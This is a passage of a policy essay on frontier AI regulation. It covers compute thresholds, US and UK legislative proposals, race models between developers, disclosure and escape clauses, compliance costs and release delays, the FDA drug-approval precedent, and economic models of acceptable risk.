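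Others object to the restrictions themselves. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to the best American models abandons the strategy of winning through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In September the White House turned to promises again, and six companies signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the commitment as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

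The federal case is evidence both for and against a power to block releases. The government acted within days, and two of the strongest developers complied. But the case also shows that a published threshold should come first. Without one, a developer can't know in advance whether its model will pass, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped the model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer.

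### Which models the laws count

A rule on releases also has to identify the models it covers, and lawmakers have mostly done this by computing power. Computing power is only a stand-in for capability, as Altman acknowledged to senators in 2023, and the difference now matters. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

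California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. If Kaplan counted the same way, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were not "frontier models" under California's act, and the company did not legally have to publish a risk report when it released them. It would still need a general framework if it had trained at least one model above the threshold. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but a less forthcoming developer could build an equally capable model below the threshold and have no obligations to the state.

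The European threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and the Commission also counts computing that a developer uses to generate artificial training data. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations is at five times the European threshold but half of California's. Exceeding the European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable.

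Even a low compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with fewer than 10^25 in about 15 months. The new model would then fall below the European threshold too, though it would be just as dangerous.

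Lawmakers could keep lowering the figure, but that would cover more and more harmless models. The June executive order avoids this problem by relying on a direct test for a dangerous ability. This is more accurate in principle, but a developer has to take the test to learn whether the scheme applies to its model, and the order makes the test voluntary. Lawmakers could also use Ball's idea of regulating companies. A law could cover any company that spends enough on developing AI, whatever the size of a particular model, and require it to test all its most capable models. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027.

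### Proposals in Congress and Westminster

Three federal proposals would put the power to block dangerous models into law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. Congress had passed none of them by 4 December.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What it would add |
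|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against others, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

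The MONITOR Act would control release most strictly, because a developer would have to wait for approval. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, since evaluators inside a company could see a model before anyone planned to sell it, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would allow the government to block releases without binding standards. This could repeat part of the federal problem of 2026, though under a law that Congress had debated and passed.

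A regulator also needs enough staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different federal proposal, under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the agency's capacity to keep up. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and suggests that, at this scale, the government might get assessments done faster by doing them itself than by building a new industry of private assessors.

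A bill that requires approval has the opposite problem, because harmless models also have to wait if an understaffed regulator falls behind. A deadline for the regulator's decision limits that delay but exposes the public to untested models, so legislators have to decide which risk to accept. They could set a firm deadline for most models and let the regulator extend it for those that show a specified dangerous capability or whose developers plan to publish the weights.

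Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government testing bodies, but it depends on developers' cooperation. No British law yet settles what a developer must measure before release, what decision must follow or who checks. These are the first three questions in the first table, and the ten gaps that the House of Commons committee listed in *Guardrails for growth* cover all three. AISI could tell ministers that a model was too dangerous to release, but they would have to ask the developer to hold it back.

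## What happens when only some developers are bound

Even if British ministers gained the power to hold back a model, they could not stop a company abroad from building it. Every law and promise described so far leaves some developers out. Standards might therefore slow down cautious, law-abiding developers and let less cautious ones overtake them, which Karnofsky called "a serious risk" in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. If careless developers then built the most powerful models first, the standards would have increased the danger.

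### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which caution slows a team down. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, which is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

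A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety is

lead ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1. The lead is the gap in capability between the top two teams. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.6 and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would have one.

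Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but it is easy to add one that requires a safety of at least 0.5. The figures below are rounded because, to overtake its rival, a team has to beat the rival's score by a tiny amount.

| Whom the rule covers | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both teams | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |
| Only the leader | Follower | 0.3 | 70% |
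| Only the follower | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |

A rule that binds only the leader produces the outcome Karnofsky feared. Binding only the follower does as much good as binding both, because a leader that knows its rival can't skimp on safety has room to be more careful than the rule requires.

A rule that covers only the leader doesn't always raise the risk, though. If it required a safety of 0.8, the leader would be so slow that the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.6. The chance of disaster would then be about 40%, lower than with no rule. In this example, a rule for the leader alone raises the risk if it requires a safety between 0.4 and 0.6, and lowers it if it is stricter. Nobody can say where a real law would fall on this scale, but showing that a less careful developer would win doesn't prove that the total risk would rise.

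Some experimental evidence supports worrying most about developers that are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead in a race game chose the unsafe option less often, while those behind had stronger incentives to take risks. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a game, so they only suggest how companies might behave.

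Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the effect of competition. In the model, three companies race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule on how much computing to use to make AI more capable, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. If only one company adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down, but not by as much.

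The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. Still, the model raises a problem for standards that regulate only precautions. In it, making every company spend a quarter of its computing on safety, instead of a twentieth, would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%, because the companies would still be racing. The accord six companies signed at the White House in September has the same problem, since it provides for audits but doesn't limit speed.

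### Should rivals know who is ahead?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | High enmity (e = 1), capabilities from 0 to 2 | Lower enmity (e = 0.5), capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

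A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. Teams without this information do neither. The settings in the second column are more dangerous overall, despite the lower enmity, because capabilities differ so little that cutting safety can easily decide the race.

Developers already test their own models, and anyone can compare the ones on sale, so complete ignorance isn't possible. A law that makes developers disclose what their models can do mainly changes what rivals know about unreleased models, which corresponds to moving from the second row of the table to the third. That raises the risk in one column and lowers it in the other, so the table is not a general argument against such laws.

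Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a conclusion more favourable to disclosure. In their game, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its internal capabilities for a while before deployment. The difference probably arises because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. A firm that chooses repeatedly can hold back on condition that the other does too, but only if it can see whether the other has.

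A disclosure rule could use both findings. Developers could publish their safeguards but report the abilities of unreleased models only to a regulator, which would announce whether any developer had crossed an agreed limit. Each company would know whether its rivals were keeping to the limit without learning exactly how close they were. This would not keep abilities entirely secret, because describing the safeguards a model needs also reveals something about what it can do.

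### Escape clauses

A standard can release a careful developer from its duties when others race ahead. METR's 2023 proposal for company safety policies, which *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes, included such a clause. A developer could continue building more capable models if it believed that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe, and keep testing for dangerous capabilities.

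Critics complain that an escape clause lets the least careful developer free everyone else from a rule by ignoring it. In the example above, the effect of the clause depends on how much safety the rule requires. With a required safety of 0.5, the clause lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 60%, because the leader competes in an ordinary race instead of being overtaken by a careless rival, but the rule then achieves nothing. With a required safety of 0.8, the clause raises the chance of disaster from about 40% to 60%.

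METR's clause also relied on an alarming announcement to push governments to act. But a company in the grey zone can't honestly announce an immediate catastrophic risk, so it might invoke the clause without alarming anyone. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause.

An escape clause would be safer in a law, because a regulator could decide whether a rival was close enough to justify using it. A developer that makes this judgement itself has a commercial interest in the answer and usually can't see its rival's unreleased models. The clause should cover only the duty to hold back a model. There is little reason to excuse any developer from measuring risk, since tests that take a few weeks can often run alongside other work and are unlikely by themselves to erase a lead of several months.

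### Pressure from staff and customers

Karnofsky's playbook relied on staff and customers to push less cautious companies to slow down or adopt at least weak standards. Amodei describes recruits telling the companies they turned down why they did so, which is evidence that this pressure sometimes works.

But this pressure depends on the careful company staying competitive. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said he expected that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, its rivals would welcome the news as "even good for our recruiting", because people who wanted to work at the frontier would join them instead. A company can therefore use its reputation to spread precautions that are easy to adopt, but it will probably lose that influence if a precaution makes it uncompetitive.

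Customers are a weaker source of pressure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report that found American companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairmen consider this a security risk, but evidently the buyers aren't concerned enough to pay more for an alternative.

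### Rules for everyone who sells in a market

A government can bind a foreign developer by setting conditions for selling in its territory, as the European Union does. The developer then has to choose between complying and giving up those customers. This works best when the market is large and complying costs little.

On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models independently before release. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called that week for such testing to become the norm. Reynolds argued that the country might lose access to frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator. Reynolds also argued that no country could pass such a law alone, because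 the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne and Reynolds are partly talking about different laws. Reynolds is right that a British law can't slow down research in California or Beijing, but a duty to test a model before selling it in Britain doesn't need to slow down anyone's research. The effect of such a duty depends on whether developers would rather comply or leave the British market.

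The fear of losing access has some basis. In oral evidence that the UK Parliament published in summer 2026, the chair of a Commons committee said the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". Britain had no law requiring tests before release at the time. Avoiding regulation therefore doesn't guarantee access, because the American government can withhold a model for its own reasons.

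Developers would also have little reason to abandon Britain over tests they already run for other governments. The EU requires them to evaluate their most capable models, so Britain could accept the same evidence and add its own checks only where that evidence was insufficient. A developer that resented being compelled might still stop giving AISI early access to its models. That risk is a reason to write a right of access into the law, though such a right would be hard to enforce against a company willing to leave.

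A bigger group of countries would have more bargaining power. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). France and Germany already apply the EU's rules, so a common standard for this group would largely mean Britain and Canada adopting those rules too.

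Rules that apply to companies selling in a market work poorly against open-weight models. A Chinese company can publish a model without selling anything in Britain, and people there can download it. The law could still regulate businesses that host the model or build products on it, but not someone who runs a copy at home.

### Acting alone, and agreeing with China

Unlike Britain, the United States has most of the leading developers. In *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay, Karnofsky considered what would happen if the United States alone banned training runs larger than those at the time. He thought this would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even without international enforcement, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the threat. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if officials enforced it inconsistently and the next president was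 likely to reverse it. Researchers might move abroad, and companies might keep improving their methods and chips, then advance extraordinarily fast once the pause ended. He had very low confidence in these judgements.

How long America could act alone depends partly on how far behind China is. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. China has much less computing power with which to close the gap. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

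A gap of a few months leaves room for tests that take a few weeks, but not for a pause of several years unless China also stops or the United States can make it stop. Karnofsky wrote in the playbook that people are too pessimistic about international standards because they think only of treaties. The United States has imposed rules on other countries through soft power, threats and cyberattacks, and he thought it could do a lot of this if the stakes were high enough. But these methods are far riskier against China than against a small country, and they could destroy the trust an agreement would need.

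After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

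An incident channel could help each side learn about dangers the other had found. But the talks have not yet produced a common test or threshold, or a way for either country to check the other's laboratories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing makes such cooperation harder by encouraging secrecy. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. The governments would have to find a way to verify an agreement and also reduce what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

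### Do the racers want to slow down?

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that too many participants in the AI race don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He therefore disagrees with the many people worried about AI who see the race as a coordination problem, in which each company would prefer to go slower but can't unless the others do too. He expected AI progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

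This view suits someone with Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic. It excuses the company from slowing down alone, and nobody can observe what its rivals would do if everyone could stop together. A company also has a commercial reason to say it isn't worried. But Karnofsky wrote in the playbook, before he worked at Anthropic, that most people pushing AI forward don't believe in or care about existential risk.

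The economic models can't settle the question because they assume that companies understand the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a high enough risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, but a company that wrongly believes the risk is low will keep racing.

Suppose the follower in the earlier example thinks disaster is impossible. It will cut its safety to zero if that helps it win, so the leader has to cut its own below 0.2 to stay ahead, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to about 80%. The leader can't prevent this by setting a good example, but a rule that forces the follower to keep its safety at 0.5 still brings the chance of disaster down to 30%, whatever the follower believes.

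If Karnofsky is right, voluntary restraint and agreements that depend on goodwill will achieve little, and compulsory rules become more important. He himself told 80,000 Hours that high assurance of safety would require ending the race and making everyone comply with the same rules. In his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, the good outcome he described included stopping any AI whose developer refused to have it measured.

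Governments can impose such a rule on companies that don't want it, but someone first has to convince the governments. Some officials may be as keen to race as the companies are, and a country that doubts the danger has little reason to sign a treaty. Measurement could help convince them even before a common rule exists. A developer or official who doubts the danger might change course after seeing a dangerous result from a model their own side had built, but is unlikely to do so because a rival has promised to be careful.

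## Whether standards slow beneficial development

A rule that bound every developer equally would stop careless companies from overtaking careful ones, but it would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. Critics argue that standards cost money, delay releases, keep small companies out, and make officials too cautious because nobody notices the people who suffer from a delay. Evidence for one of these complaints often doesn't support the others. For example, a rule might cost a developer almost nothing in salaries and fees but still keep a model off the market for months.

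### What compliance costs

The objection that standards cost too much is the easiest to check, and it is weak for the largest developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of Europe's rules for general-purpose models. That draft required internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system.

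| Computing used in training | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment | Length of extra internal evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | About €0.8 million | 1.34% | 3 months |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | About €1.0 million | 0.42% | 4 months |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | About €1.0 million | 0.22% | 4.2 months |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | About €1.4 million | 0.07% | 5.3 months |

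These figures are rough and apply to a draft that lawmakers later changed. They also come from a group that wanted stricter rules and so had a reason to estimate low costs. But the group assumed San Francisco salaries and five extra full-time staff for each model. The costs would have to be about 14 times higher to reach 1% of the investment in the largest model.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, came to a similar view of a later text in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He thought that a big company that already managed its risks sensibly would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer. The one exception he found was for the highest risk tiers, where the draft called for companies to spend 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on their largest project outside safety. He thought this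 would force them either to nearly double their engineering staff or to cut other work drastically.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several AI models to estimate, from the text of the bill, the work the RAISE Act would involve. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $395 an hour, a contractor's rate for software engineers, the highest figure comes to about $1.1 million. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the law's main duties now cover. California's law is similar, so its cost is probably of the same order.

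These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic", including his own. For example, officials expected a proposed federal reporting rule to take about 333 hours per company. Industry groups said this was far too low, and one AI model estimated 1,140 hours. Even at more than three times the official estimate, though, the cost would still be small.

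Estimates for other products are much higher. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the European Commission's estimate that the AI Act would add 6–10% to investment in "high-risk" systems, and another study's estimate of up to 17%. High-risk systems are applications in sensitive areas, such as software that screens job applicants. They cost far less to build than a frontier model and are subject to different requirements, so these percentages are a poor guide to frontier developers' compliance costs.

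Brundage worried more about wasted effort than about expense. If safety staff spend their time rewriting the same information slightly differently for each regulator, they have less time for safety work, and their colleagues come to associate safety with paperwork.

### How long testing holds up a release

Delay can cost far more than compliance work. If a new model would earn its developer €100 million a month more than the old one, keeping it off the market for 5.3 months would cost €530 million, almost 400 times the €1.4 million in the table. But The Future Society's 5.3 months are working time for a testing team, which can do much of that work while the developer is still training the model.

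The delays so far have been much shorter. California's law and Europe's Code require a report around the time of release but no waiting period. The American government's interventions in June 2026 kept GPT-5.6 in a limited preview for 13 days and took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days.

Even short delays matter to a company. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers lose less when only one company waits, because they can buy a rival's model that is nearly as good. If every developer has to wait, customers still have the previous generation of models and lose only the improvement.

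The total delay from testing depends on whether a developer may build its next model while the current one is being tested. Suppose a company takes four months to build each model, and each test takes one month. If the company can build during tests, every model comes out one month late. If it has to finish each test before starting the next model, each test adds another month to the delay, and the tenth model comes out ten months late.

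Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

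Amodei wants to slow this research down to gain time for safety work. A test that delays only the public release makes customers wait while the company's own researchers carry on. People who care most about getting useful products quickly therefore have some reason to prefer checks on internal research to long checks before release.

### Did releases slow down?

No obvious slowdown followed the new laws. California's took effect in January 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 by September, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July. This is good evidence that the law did not stop frontier releases, but it can't show whether they would have come sooner without the law.

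A careful count of releases before and after January would not show whether standards slow development either. Only about five to eight companies fall under the California law, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, and most of them were already publishing safety reports. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models may have used too little computing power to count as frontier models under the law. AI tools were also speeding up the companies' engineering during the same months, which could hide a delay. A count also gives a minor update the same weight as a major advance. New York's law will not take effect until January 2027, so no comparison is possible there yet.

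### Small developers and incumbents

The Future Society's table also shows why small companies worry. Compliance costs hardly fall as models get smaller, so their share of the investment is about 19 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. A compliance bill of €0.8 million would be prohibitive for a start-up with €1 million to spend.

Legislators in California and New York reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that neither law targets small developers. New York first defined large developers by computing power and switched to revenue in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The same amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Buhl and colleagues expect that only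 a handful of well-resourced companies would have to write safety cases, though they are unsure how long frontier development will stay this concentrated.

So the complaint about small companies mostly doesn't apply to the American state laws. But the exemption has a drawback, because a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. Brundage found an odd result of such leniency in the second draft of the European Code. Developers would have needed their own staff to attack a model before release if they kept it on their own servers, but not if they published its weights. He asked whether this was "exactly backwards", and it was, because a developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public.

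Big companies may also want rules that keep rivals out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules in its own favour. Incumbents get little protection from a disclosure law that exempts start-ups, but they would get much more from a licence that every newcomer needs, especially if they already know the officials who issue it.

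### The harm that nobody sees

An official who approves a dangerous product can expect newspaper stories and hearings. If the official delays a product that would have saved as many people as the dangerous one harmed, probably nobody complains, because the victims and their families don't know what they missed. Officials therefore have a reason to wait too long, even if they are competent and honest.

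Delay matters personally to Amodei, who writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Bostrom, the philosopher and co-author of the race model, argued in 2026 that launching superintelligence should be compared to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, for whom waiting is also dangerous, rather than to Russian roulette.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI will one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a six-week delay pushes that day back by six weeks. Almost 700,000 more people would die. But if the same delay reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by about one in 12,000, it would prevent as many deaths on average as it caused. Nobody can measure either effect that finely, so this calculation doesn't support either side by itself. It does show that a delay must actually reduce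 risk to be justified, and that even a small reduction could be enough.

Bostrom's analogy is also compatible with standards. A heart patient usually has tests before an operation, and must consent to it. But a developer that takes a risk with a powerful AI system takes it on behalf of people who were never asked for their consent.

### What happened with drugs

Economists have studied the harm from excessive caution most closely in the approval of medicines. Before 1962, an American drug company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could normally start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Congress tightened the rules after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. The new rules required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait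 for the FDA's approval before selling it. The old rules had been enough for an FDA reviewer to keep thalidomide off the American market.

The economist Sam Peltzman examined the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70. He concluded that patients lost more from missing or delayed drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and put the net harm at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

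Other evidence suggests that he blamed the law for too much. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law was evidently making drugs harder to find, though the law probably made matters considerably worse.

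A count of new drugs also gives the loss of a useless pill the same weight as the loss of a cure. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had allowed onto the market under the old rules, it judged 1,051 of them ineffective. Peltzman tried to account for this by tracking each drug's sales after launch, but that works only if doctors soon notice which drugs don't work.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines for its decisions. The typical review time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on very pessimistic assumptions, the drugs that later proved unsafe took away about 56,000 years of life. Much of the old delay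 had therefore protected nobody, and the FDA could remove it without accepting weaker evidence.

Deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe, though. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis, but the finding is plausible, since reviewers short of time may approve a drug they would otherwise have questioned.

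### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Karnofsky thinks rules on drugs and housing are often excessive, but he supports standards for AI partly because it had almost no rules in 2023. The history of drug approval is a good warning about where a licensing system for AI could end up, but it is not a good guide to the effects of a law that requires a published report.

Most AI standards also require less than the 1962 law did. Developers do not have to prove that their models are useful, so AI rules are closer to the older requirement to show that a drug was safe. And someone waiting for a new model can usually use an earlier one, while a patient whose drug is delayed in review may have no alternative.

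In other ways the comparison understates the danger of slow rules. A two-year delay would make a frontier model obsolete, while a drug would still be useful, so an AI regulator that worked at the FDA's pace would in effect ban every model it reviewed. The questions are also harder to define. The concerns about AI that Karnofsky listed in 2024 range from biological weapons to privacy and job losses, and a regulator who had to test for all of them could always find a reason to require another study.

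In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued for regulating AI models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and the government able to block unsafe models. For medicines that AI helps to discover, he worries more about rules that are too slow. New drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European systems, and he fears that a surge of AI-designed candidates will overwhelm them. He wants regulators to decide now when they will accept simulations in place of some animal tests and clinical trials.

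His company sells AI models, so it would gain from faster approval of what they discover. But by his figures, testing models would add comparatively little delay, since six weeks is about 1.5% of seven and a half years. Speeding up drug trials would probably do more to get AI's medical benefits to patients sooner than skipping safety tests on models.

### When slower adoption pays

Economic theorists have also studied how fast a society should adopt a risky technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might turn out to be harmful. People learn more about the harm over time, but some sectors can't easily go back to the old technology once they have switched, so adopting early can lock in the damage.

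Suppose the technology earns each sector 1 unit a year, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would become apparent after three years.

| Sector | Gain from three years of early use | Loss if the flaw appears | Average loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 3 | 20 | 2 | Adopt now |
| Power grids | 3 | 50 | 5 | Wait three years |

If no flaw has appeared after three years, the power grids can switch safely. Society therefore adopts the technology gradually, starting where mistakes do the least harm. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more harm to anyone locked into it.

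Without regulation, companies in this model adopt AI too fast because they don't bear all the damage it causes. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the tentative remedy is a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

The argument for waiting supports caution in power grids more directly than it supports testing before release, since a released model goes to every sector at once. The argument also depends on people learning while they wait. If a flaw shows up only in use, nobody will discover it while everyone waits. In that case, a limited release to a few low-risk users is more useful than a long delay for everybody.

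### How much risk the gains could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, consumption grows by 10% in each year that society uses AI, and each of those years carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society chooses how long to use AI before switching it off for good.

Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

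value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk.

The right side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. Jones puts the left side at about 6 for the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. The best stopping point therefore depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption:

| Value of extra consumption | Annual risk | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total chance of extinction |
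|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly | 1% | After 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Falls faster | 1% | After about 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| Either | 2% | Never start | Unchanged | 0% |

(In the first row, doubling people's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing. In the second, each doubling adds half as much as the last.)

The recommended risk of extinction, a startling one in three, falls to 4% with one small change in the assumptions, so the model is no guide to the right level of risk. But it does show that people who agree on every fact about AI can disagree enormously about how much risk to take, because they value extra wealth differently.

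Longer lives change the result more than greater wealth does. Jones finds that if AI also doubled life expectancy, even people in the more cautious group might accept a risk of around 25%, because they would then be weighing a risk to life against the chance of a longer one. Critics of delay can reasonably call AI's medical benefits their best argument.

But Jones treats the risk as fixed, and standards are meant to reduce it. Amodei objects to the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because the danger depends on how developers build and test their models. In Jones's model, AI isn't worth using at all if the annual risk is 2%. If standards for testing and safeguards cut the risk to 1%, AI becomes worth using, even if the precautions lower growth from 10% to 7%.

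Jones also considers only a permanent stop. A summary for non-economists, also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to temporary pauses. In its corrected calculations, pausing is the better choice in some cases.

### Do rules make people trust AI?

Some supporters go further, claiming that standards speed up beneficial use. The House of Commons business committee put the idea into the title of its report, *Guardrails for growth*. The Future Society described one version during the negotiations over Europe's AI Act, when many experts warned that businesses might hesitate to build products on a general-purpose model without guarantees about how predictably it would behave.

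Approval helps the market for medicines because patients can't test a pill themselves, so they rely on somebody who has. A hospital that buys an AI system has the same problem, and a credible certificate could save it a great deal of checking.

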